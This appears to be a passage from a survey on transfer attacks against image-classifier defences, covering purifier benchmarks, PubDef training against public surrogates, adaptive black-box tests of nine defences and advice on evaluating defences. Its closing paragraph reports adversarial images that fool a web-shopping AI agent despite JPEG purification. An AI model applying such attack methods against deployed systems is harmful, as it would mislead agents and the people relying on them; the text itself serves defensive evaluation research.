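In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added a diffusion purifier whose gradients they could compute to the surrogate. They averaged the loss over several random noise draws and ran ordinary PGD, without momentum or any other transfer technique. With a budget of only 4/255, the attack succeeded against other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. These purifiers included blurring, JPEG compression and several diffusion methods, including DiffPure.

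The attacker had an important advantage because the surrogate and the targets used the same classifier behind the purifier. Even so, the images transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers when the surrogate's purifier was weak. Keeping the choice of purifier secret therefore offers little protection if the attacker knows the classifier and has a good purifier of the same general kind.

### Newer attacks on the same defences

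In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues tested HGD, randomised smoothing and DiffPure against attacks generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives error rates in percent, with an ordinary Inception v3 for comparison.

| Attack | Inception v3 | HGD | Smoothing | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
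| Translation-invariant | 38.9 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 32.3 |
| MEF | 91.4 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 88.9 |
| DRA | 95.0 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 75.3 |

Against MI-FGSM, all three defences look useful. Against OPS, HGD does no better than the undefended network, and DiffPure does only slightly better.

These rates include images that the defended models would have mislabelled anyway. Judging by the lowest error rates in the benchmark, those make up roughly 1.4% of images for HGD, 26% for smoothing and 8% for DiffPure. MI-FGSM fooled HGD on an estimated 17% of the remaining images, smoothing on 2% and DiffPure on 5%. For OPS the estimates are 98%, 59% and 88%. Smoothing held up best against OPS, but DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate, fooled it on an estimated 81%.

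OPS probably still works after purification because its changes have to work on resized, rescaled and randomly perturbed images. The other attacks' results fit this explanation. The translation-invariant attack barely beats MI-FGSM on Inception v3 but causes more than twice as many errors on DiffPure. Momentum adds little on DiffPure, where plain FGSM, with a 15.8% error rate, does slightly better than MI-FGSM.

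Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that non-targeted tests at 16/255 can mislead, since changes that large may damage the image enough to confuse any model. Targeted attacks are a good check because such damage is unlikely to produce one chosen label out of a thousand. The targeted version of OPS produced the chosen label on 70.0% of images against HGD, 36.3% against smoothing and 39.1% against DiffPure, so image damage cannot mainly explain its success.

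The DiffPure figures may depend on the number of denoising steps. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), which follows the same framework as the benchmark, used a single step. In *ADBM*'s CIFAR-10 tests, reducing the steps from 100 to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 84.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 41.0%. DiffPure might therefore resist OPS somewhat better with more steps, though it would run more slowly.

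### Training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues built PubDef for a narrower threat, an attacker who can use any public model for the same task as a surrogate but cannot train or fine-tune one. The attacker can send finished adversarial images to the target but cannot make the many queries that a query attack requires. The model's owner has to stop other attackers by different means, such as keeping the weights secret and monitoring queries.

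This leaves the attacker with a finite list of choices, each a pair of a surrogate and an attack method. PubDef trains the network on clean images and on examples from some of these pairs:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, J(\theta, x_i', y)\Big]$$

Here $x_i'$ is the image made with pair $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight of that pair. Ensemble adversarial training also used examples from fixed models, but mixed them with one-step examples from the network itself. PubDef uses only examples from other models and makes them with multi-step PGD. Developers can generate them all in advance, so 50 passes through the data take about half the computation of multi-step adversarial training.

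#### Choosing the source models

Training against every public model would take a lot of computation. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a source model was trained mattered most, so they sorted public models into four groups: ordinary models, models adversarially trained under a per-pixel limit, models adversarially trained under an L2 limit, and models trained to withstand corruption such as blur. They picked one model from each group, starting with the most robust model in each of the three robust groups. If the trained network was weakest against a different model from one of the groups, they swapped that model in and retrained. They used three groups for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because public models with L2 training were hard to find.

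On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ordinary source model lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.6% to 83.4%, and leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it to 56.9%. Using all 24 public models instead of four added only about one percentage point.

#### Results

The tests combined 24 public surrogates with 11 attack methods, for 264 attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and under the most successful of these attacks. The adversarially trained models were the most robust on RobustBench among those with the same architecture as PubDef.

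| Dataset | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | PubDef, clean | PubDef, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 68.8 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 36.2 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

Without a defence, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. PubDef also lost much less clean accuracy than adversarial training did. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was less than two points below the undefended model's 80.4%.

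Part of PubDef's lead under attack comes from its higher clean accuracy, but a large difference remains on the images each model classified correctly before the attack. The strongest attack fooled the adversarially trained ImageNet model on about 43% of those images and PubDef on about 20%, assuming the attacks corrected no existing mistakes.

PubDef also kept most of its accuracy against attacks it had not trained on. Its ImageNet accuracy was 70.6% under the attacks used in training and 63.0% under the strongest unseen attack, which combined Nesterov momentum with several image transformations and used a ResNet-50 surrogate, the same architecture as the target. PGD with momentum was also among the strongest methods. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred examples occupy a small part of the space of allowed changes, so a few of them can represent the rest.

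When training left out one group, the strongest attack always came from that group, so a new kind of public model could expose a new weakness. The eleven attack methods did not include OPS or DRA.

#### Outside the threat model

PubDef offers no protection if the weights leak, since a white-box PGD attack reduces its accuracy to 0%. It is also weak against query attacks. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries by the Square attack cut its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding a little random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy to 79.8% and the adversarially trained model's to 78.9%, so PubDef can match adversarial training against this attack if it has a separate defence against queries.

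The threat model also excludes attackers who train a private surrogate. Yuan and colleagues showed that such attackers can copy even a robust model, although the attack took millions of queries.

### Nine defences under adaptive attack

The gap between a defence's own tests and later ones was already clear in 2020, when Mahmood and colleagues tested nine recent defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Most of the nine papers had concentrated on white-box attacks. Mahmood and colleagues instead gave the attacker up to all of the training images and let the attacker query the defended model for labels. The attacker trained a surrogate on those labels to imitate both the classifier and its defence, then ran six attacks on the surrogate.

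Researchers tested nine defences and measured how many more adversarial examples each defended model classified correctly than an undefended one. On each dataset, seven of the nine gained less than 25 percentage points under every attack, and some did worse than no defence. Buffer Zones did best, gaining 66.7 points against the momentum attack on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy on clean images fell by 17 points. It runs several classifiers, each with its own secret image transformation, and rejects any image on which they disagree. These rejections also deprive the attacker of labels for training the surrogate.

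The momentum attack was the strongest of the six against the undefended networks on both datasets. Juuti and colleagues, by contrast, found that momentum reduced non-targeted transfer from an extracted surrogate. The surrogates in the present experiments also learned from the target's labels, so extraction alone does not seem to remove the benefit of momentum.

### How to test a defence

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that every new defence needs both white-box and adaptive black-box tests, since gradient masking can make white-box attacks look weak. Transfer tests alone are not enough either, because PubDef's accuracy collapses under white-box attack.

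The transfer tests should also use current attacks. A developer who tested DiffPure only with MI-FGSM would have measured an error rate of 13.3% and missed the 88.9% under OPS. The surrogates should resemble the target as closely as an attacker could plausibly make them. A purifier should be tested with a surrogate that has a purifier in front of it, and an adversarially trained network with a robust surrogate. Developers should report the result for the strongest combination of attack and surrogate as well as the average.

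Wang, Zheng and colleagues count only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack, and they use a budget of 4/255 for non-targeted attacks. They also divide the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. If a transfer attack fools a model on 9% of images and a white-box attack fools it on 36%, the ratio is 0.25. A low transfer rate with a high ratio means that the model is robust in general and that the attacker loses little by not having its weights.

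The same problems now appear in defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression, which takes little compute, as a defence on 60 web-shop pages. The agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker accounted for it.
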